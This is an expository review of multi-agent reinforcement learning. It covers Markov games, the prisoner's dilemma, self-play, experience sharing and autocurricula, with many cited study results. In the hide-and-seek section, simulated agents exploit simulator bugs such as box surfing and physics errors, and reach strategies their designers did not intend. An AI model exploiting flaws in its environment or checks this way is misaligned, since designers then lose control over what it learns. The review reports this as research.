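# Cooperation and Competition among Learning Agents

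## Learning agents and the games they play

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several programs learning at the same time in a shared environment. Each program is a learning agent, meaning it changes its behaviour in response to reward or experience. The environment may be a board game, a simulated warehouse, a market or a conversation between language models. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so when one changes how it acts, the problem the others face changes too.

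Does learning alongside others help an agent learn faster, or learn skills it would not learn alone? How can agents that each pursue their own reward come to cooperate? And when a group of agents works together smoothly, how can an observer tell whether the group is simply cooperating or is exploiting someone outside it?

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed is its policy, and learning consists of changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of

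r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today.

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore everything that happened earlier. A classic algorithm for such problems, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm revises one entry:

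Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the correct values. This guarantee assumes that the rules of the environment don't change.

### From one learner to several

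When there is a second agent, the result of an action also depends on what the other agent does at the same moment. The model for this is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which also depends on what all of them do. An agent often sees only part of the state, as a poker player does.

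Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, before reinforcement learning existed. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994) brought it to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which pointed out that the usual theory could not account for a second adaptive agent because it treated everything outside the learner as fixed in its behaviour. A Markov decision process is a Markov game in which only one agent has a choice. A Markov game with a single state is a table of payoffs, and such tables make it easiest to see how the agents' interests relate.

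### Three kinds of game

In the tables below, one player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Rock, paper, scissors is the usual example.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

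In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who learns that a player always chooses rock can win every round with paper, and any other fixed choice can be beaten in the same way. The safe policy is to play each action with probability one third, which guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent.

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each must keep to its left or its right.

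| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The robots' interests do not conflict here, but they can still fail because each has to match a choice it cannot see in advance. Longer games of this kind add another difficulty. Du and colleagues note that a single shared reward does not show which agent's action earned it, so an unhelpful agent can collect the same reward as a useful one.

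Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is by far the largest class. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses a standard taxonomy of simple games to show that few involve purely conflicting interests, and reports that reinforcement learning research had leaned towards those few. The reasons were partly practical. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), zero-sum games are simpler to analyse, performance is easy to score by whether the program wins, and the program can be trained against increasingly skilled opponents. We can therefore learn rather little from the early successes in go and chess about how learning agents behave when they could gain by working together.

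### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

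| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Take the row player. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is better either way, so in a single round the row player need not even guess what the other will do. The column player's position is the same. Both defect and receive 1 each, when both could have had 3. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not help them either: 5 and 0 average 2.5, which is less than 3.)

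A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In this game, if both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, which rules out those two cells as well. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. The robots in the corridor have two equally good equilibria, both left and both right, and their difficulty is choosing the same one. In rock, paper, scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move with equal probability.

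The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950. The colleagues did not defect in every round, and Flood and Dresher took this as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash replied that a hundred rounds with the same partner form one long game, in which players can reward or punish earlier moves. Repetition does change the problem considerably, as the discussion of reciprocity between learning agents will show.

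Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, regard the Nash equilibrium as a widely accepted definition of good play in two-player zero-sum games, but only as a guide in games with more players or mixed motives. Even when an equilibrium exists, learners may not find it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment rule meeting a minimal set of requirements can lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

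In a social dilemma, each agent has an incentive to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. Most of the simulated worlds in which researchers study cooperation are sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating means following a policy over many steps rather than making a single move.

### Why other learners make learning harder

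Suppose now that the players are learning agents that keep adjusting their policies, and that an agent's partner currently cooperates with probability q. On average, the agent earns 3q by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is positive for every q. An agent that adjusts its policy only to increase its own reward will drift towards defection whatever its partner does, and so will its partner.

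Meanwhile, each agent's environment gets worse even if its own policy stays the same. An agent that always cooperates earns 2.7 per round when its partner cooperates nine times in ten, but only 0.3 once the partner has learned to cooperate one time in ten. This is called non-stationarity, meaning that each learner's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change even when the rules of the game and the agent's own policy do not.

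Learning among other agents is difficult when those agents are learning too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that if the others follow fixed policies, even random ones, a single learner can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary methods. Once they adapt, Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee, because past experience reflects policies the other agents no longer follow. Averaging over more data would reduce random noise, but it does not solve this problem. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the changes are structured because they come from the other agents' learning processes. An agent could in principle anticipate that structure, or even influence it.

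The simplest approach is to let every agent learn as if it were alone. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, such independent learners may never converge, yet they often perform acceptably in practice. The results need careful testing because convergence is not guaranteed, but the missing guarantee is little reason to expect failure.

### Self-play

A learning agent needs an opponent, and the easiest to supply is a copy or earlier version of itself. Training against such opponents is called self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pattern common to its many forms: keep a pool of policies, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the pool, add the result, and recalculate which opponents to draw next. When two sides have different roles, as when pursuing drones learn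 to catch a target that is learning to escape, one side can freeze its policy while the other adapts, and then they swap. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this alternation as the usual practice.

Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the task never stays too easy for long. This is the simplest source of an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that agents create for one another by adapting to each other. However, an agent may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat other opponents. To guard against this, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Whenever the current agent beat a past version,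 the system lowered that version's score and chose it less often, which shifted training away from opponents the agent could no longer learn from.

A small experiment in Littman's 1994 paper shows that success in training can be misleading. Two players on a four-by-five grid tried to carry a ball into the opposing goal. Littman trained one Q-learning agent for a million steps against another of identical design, then froze its policy. The agent won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written program. Littman then trained a new challenger specifically to beat the frozen policy, and the agent won no games against it.

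The cause is the same as in rock, paper, scissors. Q-learning settles on one action in each state, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Littman's alternative, minimax-Q, assumes the worst possible opponent and can learn to randomise. Trained the same way, it won 37.5% of its games against a challenger trained to beat it, which is a substantial share but short of the even score that perfect play would secure. The experiment is tiny by present standards, but training a new opponent to exploit a policy's weaknesses is a much harder test than measuring its win rate against familiar players. Modern self-play usually lacks a guarantee too, though Gemp and colleagues found that it still performs well.

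### Language models as learning agents

A language model can learn in two ways. The first is through updates to its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Reinforcement learning applies directly to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually comes when the response is complete. Training then changes the weights to make high-reward responses more likely. These changes last and affect everything the model does afterwards.

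The second way leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model's output depends on its context, the text it is given, so a record of earlier attempts can change what it does next. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested this with a deliberately simple setup. After each response, they gave the model a number labelled as a reward, then repeated the task with all earlier responses and rewards in the prompt. Performance rose as the record grew, on tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to simulated science experiments, and fell when they removed the rewards. They concluded that the model was doing reinforcement learning within its context.

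Later evidence puts that conclusion in doubt. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but falsified the rewards. Flipping the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, reduced the improvement only slightly, and random rewards or none worked about as well as true ones. A second test covered six models and 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, or 360 model-problem pairs, with the same five past attempts shown under every reward condition. True rewards beat flipped rewards, random rewards and a prompt with no past attempts in only 14 of those pairs. The models seemed mostly to imitate what they saw. Showing one model its old programs roughly doubled the rate at which it reproduced them, from 16.3% to 34.3%.

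The two studies contradict each other on what happens without rewards, and the choice of models may be part of the reason. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models and raw records of past attempts. Larger models, or models that first write a summary of what went wrong, could respond more strongly to reward. Language models do adapt to experience in their context, but for now we can't assume that reward drives this adaptation. A model that increasingly cooperates over a series of rounds in a game may be responding to its payoffs, or it may be continuing the pattern of the rounds it can see.

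Training can, however, produce adaptation within the context that increases the agent's reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used small sequence models, which, like language models, predict what comes next from what came before. They trained an agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a wide range of fixed strategies, without telling it which one it was facing. The agent learned to infer its opponent's strategy from the moves and switch to the best reply within the same 100 rounds, with no change to its weights. When such agents also train against each other, each faces a partner that adapts from round to round, and whose way of adapting changes from one game to the next as training updates its weights.

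## Learning faster by sharing experience

Other learners make an agent's environment less stable, but they also explore it. If one agent finds that a corridor is a dead end and shares this, the others could avoid exploring it themselves. How much a group gains from sharing depends heavily on what is measured.

Learning "faster" can mean that the group takes less elapsed time, that each agent needs less experience, or that all the agents together need less experience. Experience is counted in steps or in episodes, where an episode is one full run of the task. Papers on sharing often also report a higher final level, which is the agents' performance once they stop improving. Elapsed time may be all that matters for agents running on spare computers, but total experience matters more if every episode wears out a robot.

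### Counting episodes

In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) gave each agent its own copy of a standard control task, balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agents learned from stored experience using a neural-network version of Q-learning. After every episode, each agent requested experience from situations it had rarely met, and the others sent up to 128 records at a time. An agent completed the task when it balanced the pole almost perfectly in ten episodes in a row.

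The published figures count the episodes each agent needed, so the total for a group is roughly that figure times the number of agents.

| Agents | Median episodes per agent | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 254 |
| 2 | 111 | 222 |
| 4 | 99 | 396 |
| 10 | 123 | 1,230 |

Four agents working in parallel finish in well under half the episodes that one agent needs, but together they use 396 episodes, over 50% more than the single agent. Ten agents together use nearly five times as much experience as one, and each learns more slowly than an agent in a pair. Souza and colleagues did not limit the total experience each agent received from the others, and they suspect that beyond some point the extra experience stops helping.

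By the median, two agents together needed slightly fewer episodes than a single agent, 222 against 254. By the mean, they saved almost nothing, since a single agent needed 318 episodes and two agents needed 154 each, or 309 in total. The mean and median differ because some solitary agents were very slow, and sharing helped mostly by shortening the slowest runs. The slowest quarter of solitary agents needed 403 episodes or more, while with four agents the slowest quarter needed 122 or more. The fastest quarter improved much less, from 132 episodes or fewer to 90 or fewer.

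The results also depended on which experience the agents shared. When two agents exchanged records picked at random, each still needed 318 episodes on average. In another variant, agents favoured sending records of outcomes they had predicted poorly, and 26 of 100 agents failed to complete the task within 1,000 episodes, though none had failed when learning alone by the same method.

### Pooled experience and the other agents' behaviour

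The agents in the cart experiment never meet, but they pool their experience by using each other's records as extra data. In a shared world, an agent's behaviour can also affect how others learn by changing their task. Agents playing hide-and-seek create new problems for each other in this way, as do language models that train by playing games against themselves. The players don't need each other's records in either case.

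Pooling experience has a limit that learning from behaviour does not. If ten agents practise in separate copies of a task and pool their records, a single learner could run the same ten policies one after another, keep all the records, and learn exactly as much from the same total experience, though it would take longer. Pooling can therefore save a lot of elapsed time, but it cannot reduce the total experience needed below what the best possible single learner would need. It can still require less experience than a particular algorithm that explores badly when alone, which may be why two agents sometimes need less in total than one. This argument does not apply when the agents share a world, because a solitary learner cannot practise working with a partner however long it trains.

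### Tan's hunters

Ming Tan's *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (1993) contains early experiments on both effects. A group has more chances than a single agent to find a reward, so Tan compared agents that shared information with the same number of agents that did not.

The agents were hunters on a small grid, chasing prey that moved at random. Each hunter could see the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited distance. It received a reward for a catch and a small penalty for every other move. All the hunters used Q-learning, and Tan measured how many steps they took to make a catch, both during training and after their performance had settled.

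In one set of experiments, the hunters shared sensations. Tan began with a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey, but reported what it saw. A hunter that saw no prey could use the scout's report, which helped it catch prey in fewer steps, especially when the scout could see far. Next, two hunters scouted for each other. They outperformed independent hunters when they could see far, but did worse in training when they could not, because a hunter would lose sight of the prey before its partner could learn to follow the report.

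Other hunters shared what they had experienced or learned. After a catch, a hunter could send its partner the whole episode, which the partner would replay as its own experience. The hunters could also average their policies at intervals, or both use and update a single policy. All three methods sped up learning without changing final performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any method was better than the others, though novices learned even faster from the episodes of an expert hunter. Both groups had the same number of hunters, so those that shared needed less total experience than those that did not. The experiment did not test whether two sharing hunters need less total experience than one hunter alone.

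For the joint tasks, Tan changed the rules so that a catch required two hunters on or next to the prey. Independent hunters headed straight for the nearest prey, and when there were two prey they often chased different ones and failed. Hunters that could also perceive their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn, but later overtook the independent hunters. Those that also shared their sensations learned slowest at first but performed best in the end. The ranking was the same with a single prey, even though heading straight for it might seem to be enough. Tan took this as a sign that the partners had learned better patterns of approach, something like herding, although these patterns were hard to analyse.

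### A bound on learning time

Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out how learning time should shrink as a group grows. The analysis concerns Q-learning agents that receive a reward only at a goal and start with no idea where the goal is, so each must first stumble on it by random moves. Now let n such agents watch one another, with every agent treating the states, actions and rewards of all the others as its own experience. The expected time to learn the best path then falls towards a minimum at a rate of order 1/n. In symbols,

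T(n) ≤ T_min + C/n

where T_min is the time that no number of agents can remove and C depends on the task. Suppose for illustration that the bound is exact, with T_min = 20 steps and C = 980. One agent then needs 1,000 steps. Ten agents need 118 each, or 1,180 in total, and a hundred need about 30 each, or nearly 3,000 in total. Elapsed time keeps falling, ever more slowly, while total experience rises.

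The result assumes that every agent observes every other perfectly and that actions always have the same effect. Whitehead called the assumptions about observation overly simplistic. Even when all these assumptions hold, the time a group of beginners needs may still grow exponentially with the distance to the goal. If 55% of the random moves that change the distance lead away from the goal, each additional step of distance multiplies the search time by about 1.2, and fifty additional steps multiply it by more than 20,000. Having ten times as many agents will hardly offset that increase. Watching a skilled agent helps far more. Under suitable conditions, the learner's time then grows only in proportion to the length of the best path.

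### Shared-experience actor-critic

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applied pooling to neural networks whose agents act in the same world. An actor-critic agent has two parts. The actor is its policy, π, which gives a probability for each action. The critic, V, estimates how much reward will follow from a given observation. After an action, the agent compares the outcome with what the critic expected:

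A = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

Here r is the reward, o the observation before the action and o′ the observation after it. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage A is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if A is negative.

The shared version adds the other agents' records. At each step of training:

1. All the agents act, each with its own policy, and each records its observation, action, reward and next observation.
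2. Agent i updates its actor and critic from its own record, as an independent learner would.
3. Agent i takes the record of each other agent k and computes the advantage of k's action, using its own critic.
4. It updates from that record too, multiplying the update by the weight πᵢ(a|o) / πₖ(a|o), the probability that i would have chosen the action divided by the probability with which k chose it.

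The weight corrects for the fact that the record came from a different policy. If k chose an action with probability 0.5 and i would have chosen it with probability 0.25, the record counts half. The complete loss for agent i's actor is

Lᵢ = −log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) Aᵢ − λ Σ [πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ|oₖ)] log πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) Aₖ

where the sum runs over all the other agents, agent i's critic supplies both advantages, and λ sets how much their experience counts. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found that the exact value made little difference.

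They compared this method with independent learners and with a single policy trained on everyone's data, in four environments where rewards were rare. In the hardest warehouse task, four simulated robots fetching shelves made about 24 deliveries per episode with shared experience, 14 as independent learners and 10 with the single policy. In a hunting task, only the sharing agents learned to catch the prey. In the warehouse tasks, groups of N sharing agents began to improve after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent agents needed. All agents act at every step in both conditions, so sharing reduced the total experience needed by a group of fixed size, as in Tan's experiments. But sharing made no clear difference in the easiest foraging task, and in a battle game the agents mostly learned to run away.

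Sharing experience raised the agents' final performance, which pooling had left unchanged for Tan's hunters. More data cannot fully explain the gain, because the single policy also trained on all the data and ended lower. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how the agents affect each other. Among independent learners, one robot often learned first and made all the deliveries, which left the others few rewards to learn from. Sharing kept the agents learning at a similar pace, while separate policies let them behave differently. This is a conjecture, but it fits the learning curves, in which independent agents improved at different times and the slowest ended with the lowest returns.

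### Group learning since 2025

*Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) proves the 1/n pattern, called a linear speed-up, for federated Q-learning, where agents learn separately and combine their results at intervals. Each of n agents needs about 1/n of the samples that one agent would need alone, so the total stays about the same. The proof is for Markov decision processes, whose rules do not change as the agents learn.

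The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) tested federated learning on four simulated movement tasks and measured speed in two ways. Groups of two, four and eight agents learned faster than a single agent, measured by samples per agent, and reached higher rewards. A separate test fixed the total number of samples and measured elapsed time, with the slowest agent taking about four times as long as the fastest. Agents that sent updates as soon as the updates were ready finished much sooner than agents that waited for one another.

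*Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Wu, Zeng and Mu, 2025) reports far larger gains. Three agents, each with a different learning algorithm, practised in separate copies of an Atari game and sent one another their current policies. At each step, an agent could follow its own policy or act on its peers' suggestions, and under one of the rules it could replace its policy with a better peer's. Over 43 games, this gave 129 comparisons between an agent in the group and one learning alone. The group agent learned faster in 96% of them and more than 100 times faster in 72%.

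Three agents have only three times the data of one, so pooling alone cannot explain a hundredfold gain. In 53 of the 93 cases counted as more than 100 times faster, the solitary agent never reached the group agent's best score, so these cases reflect its final level more than its speed. For each game and agent, Wu and colleagues also reported the result from whichever of three rules for combining suggestions worked best. Under one rule, an agent tried its peers' actions and compared the resulting states before choosing, and a count of ordinary steps may omit those trials. Perhaps most important, an agent with a weak algorithm could adopt the policy of an agent with a strong one. It would then learn much faster than it would alone, but not necessarily faster than the strong agent would alone. Capable peers do seem to help, but the factor of 100 is a poor estimate of what a group saves in total.

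Language models can pool experience too. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a small model on puzzles in arithmetic and logic. Each copy updated its weights on eight questions per round, with eight attempted answers to each. The total reward over training was 562 when each copy used only its own questions and answers, 854 when two of the eight questions and their answers came from other copies, 1,093 when four did, and 946 when six did.

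With four borrowed questions, each model wrote half as many answers as a model learning alone, yet the group earned nearly twice the reward. Part of the gain may have come from filtering. The sharing models could discard borrowed questions that carried no learning signal, such as those where every answer was wrong, while the solitary models had to train on everything they produced. In a later open trial with thousands of volunteers' computers, nobody filtered the shared answers, and the same small model still did better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds. A stronger model did about as well alone as in the group.

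Heavy borrowing also made performance fluctuate. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse models' answers, and that a group that mostly borrows adds too little to the common pool. Wu and colleagues likewise found that when a more advanced agent received a beginner's experience, the advanced agent could fail to learn.

### What sharing costs

How much agents must communicate depends on what they share. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for agents that learn many tasks in sequence. Each agent queries all the others to find out whether any has learned its current task better, then copies the relevant part of the best one's network. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of agents, but the number of copies, which are much larger, grows only linearly.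 On 16 tasks, groups of four and twelve agents learned faster than a single agent by a factor close to or above the group's size. The gain was smaller with only three tasks. When simulated connection failures halved the number of queries, the number of copies fell only from 28.4 to 27.5 per agent.

Agents can often share less experience without losing much performance. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) trained agents at mobile-phone base stations to limit interference between neighbouring cells. When the agents shared 75% less experience, the network kept 98% of the efficiency it achieved with full sharing.

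Another drawback of sharing experience is too much agreement. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) discusses agents that pool all their data and then explore wherever the pooled estimates look most promising. Since they all compute the same estimates, they go to the same places, and the group explores little more widely than one agent would. A remedy is to add different random noise to each agent's estimates.

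In a shared world, non-stationarity also makes records go out of date, and an old record can mislead the agent that receives it. The cart-balancing and Atari agents avoided this problem by practising in separate copies of their environments. Shared-experience actor-critic reduces it by using only fresh records, but its weights correct only for the difference between the sender's policy and the receiver's, not for changes in the other agents' behaviour.

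Finally, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, because n agents with m actions each have mⁿ combinations. Two hunters with four moves each have 16 joint actions, and ten hunters have more than a million. A learner that chooses for the whole group, or estimates the value of every combination, must handle all of them, and pooling records does not reduce their number. The number of situations each agent can distinguish can grow in the same way. If a hunter can distinguish 25 relative positions, one prey and one partner give 625 combinations, and a second partner raises that to 15,625. An agent can keep its own problem small by ignoring its partners, as Tan's independent hunters did, but those hunters ended up with the worst results in the joint tasks.

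## How opponents and partners set each other new tasks

Sharing records can save agents time, but it doesn't change their task. Agents that share a world can also set one another new tasks, and the resulting sequence is called an autocurriculum. Nobody arranges this sequence, whereas a teacher plans a school curriculum in advance, usually from easy to hard.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "autocurriculum", which has since acquired a second meaning. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), a language model creates its own curriculum without any other learner, by focusing its training on the questions it currently gets wrong.

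### The argument for autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues wanted to explain where new skills come from. Reinforcement learning can refine a behaviour that an agent already shows now and then, but a complicated behaviour, such as building a shelter, almost never happens by chance, so there is nothing to refine. Researchers can help by designing many varied environments, but this is slow work, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues proposed that other learners could supply the variety instead. Their argument has four steps:

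1. An agent that practises a fixed task can learn only what that task demands.
2. If another agent learns in the same world, its changes in behaviour change the first agent's task.
3. Such a change can make an old solution worse than the alternatives, which pushes the agent out of a habit it would otherwise have kept.
4. Under some conditions the new tasks build on one another, so that the agents accumulate skills.

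They illustrate the first two steps with a one-player game on a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and the best solution is to line the edge of the board. A learner that finds this solution has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the black ones, and the result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

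The example is good, but it shows a limit only for tasks that a learner can exhaust. Proving theorems, for example, has no obvious limit and needs no opponent. The second step is hard to dispute because it restates non-stationarity. In the prisoner's dilemma, non-stationarity was an obstacle to learning, but Leibo and colleagues see it as a source of new things to learn.

The third step relies on an idea called exploration by exploitation. A reinforcement learner usually has to divide its time between exploiting (doing what has worked best so far) and exploring (trying something else in case it works better). When other agents change, a learner that only exploits can end up exploring anyway. Suppose a seeker in a game of hide-and-seek finds the hiders in 70% of games by searching on foot and in 40% by first fetching a ramp to climb over walls, so it searches on foot. If the hiders then learn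 to wall themselves in, searching on foot might succeed in only 10% of games while the ramp still works in 40%. The seeker will then switch to the ramp, although it is still only doing what works best.

(The percentages are invented.) The argument also assumes that the seeker has tried the ramp often enough to know its value. When the opponents change, the agent loses its reason to keep an old habit, but it still has to find the new behaviour by chance, which can take an enormous number of games.

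Leibo and colleagues distinguish challenges that come from rivals from challenges of keeping a group together. A hider who finds a better hiding place poses the first kind. Herders who share a pasture face the second. Each gains by grazing more animals, but if they all do so, they ruin the pasture. One herder's restraint makes no difference, so any solution has to change the behaviour of many herders at once, perhaps through a rule with penalties. Enforcing the rule then takes effort that each herder would rather leave to the others, which is a new social dilemma. Solving one problem of cooperation can therefore create another, just as one side's new tactic can provoke a new tactic from the other side.

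The fourth step is the most doubtful, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. Agents may keep relearning the same things in a cycle, as players of rock, paper, scissors do. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because culture preserves old inventions. This gives little reason to expect the same of learning programs, but Go provides some evidence that programs can accumulate skill too. David Silver, who helped develop the Go program AlphaGo Zero, describes its 40 days of self-play in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

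### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI in a simulated physical world, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each agent saw only what was in front of it and in its line of sight.

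A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nobody received a reward during this period. At each later step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area received a penalty of −10. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

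All the agents used the same policy and trained by self-play. Their behaviour went through six stages:

| Stage | Who adapted | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Build shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
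| 4 | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | "Surf" on boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock all the boxes they are not using before building | Later still |

Box surfing exploited a quirk of the simulation that let an agent move itself, and any box it was holding, even when it was off the ground. Seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

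This strongly supports the second and third steps of the argument. Each new behaviour was a response to the opponents' previous one, and the seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders built shelters. The reward stayed the same throughout. Teammates also learned to divide the work, and each hider often brought its own box to the building site. However, the gain from adding hiders was modest. When defending against surfing, two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more.

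In the standard configuration, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence. (The table gives 110 million because it uses the rounder figures from the paper's account of the stages.) Training took only 34 hours because many computers ran games in parallel. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of data in each update to a quarter, training never converged. They also gave each agent's critic a full view of the world during training. Without this view, and with the same amount of computation, the agents never got beyond using ramps.

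The stages also depended on a varied world. With random walls, all six appeared, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of seven boxes. With no walls, the agents reached four stages if team size and the number of boxes varied, and only two if each team had a single agent. In some of these simpler worlds, the hiders only ran away and carried boxes as shields. Competition gave the agents more to learn, but it was not enough to produce all six stages without a sufficiently varied world. Baker and colleagues believe that even the full game is unlikely to produce a seventh stage, because it allows only a limited range of strategies.

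In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They trained each new program against all its predecessors. The programs became robust against opponents in general, which suggests that their skills built up. But separate runs converged on similar behaviour, so more competition did not keep increasing variety.

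The hide-and-seek agents were also very good at finding errors in the simulation. Apart from surfing, hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. Sometimes they surprised their designers without exploiting any errors. In one variant the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. An autocurriculum leads agents towards whatever strategy beats the current opponent, and designers have only indirect control over which strategy that is.

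### Competition and curiosity

Could the agents have learned to use boxes and ramps without opponents? A common way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, which researchers call intrinsic motivation or, more loosely, curiosity. Baker and colleagues tried two versions. The simpler one counts how often the agent has been in each situation s and pays it

0.1 / √N(s)

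where N(s) is the count. A first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth visit earns 0.01. The other version, random network distillation, uses a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict its output. Predictions are poor in unfamiliar situations, and the agent's reward is the prediction error.

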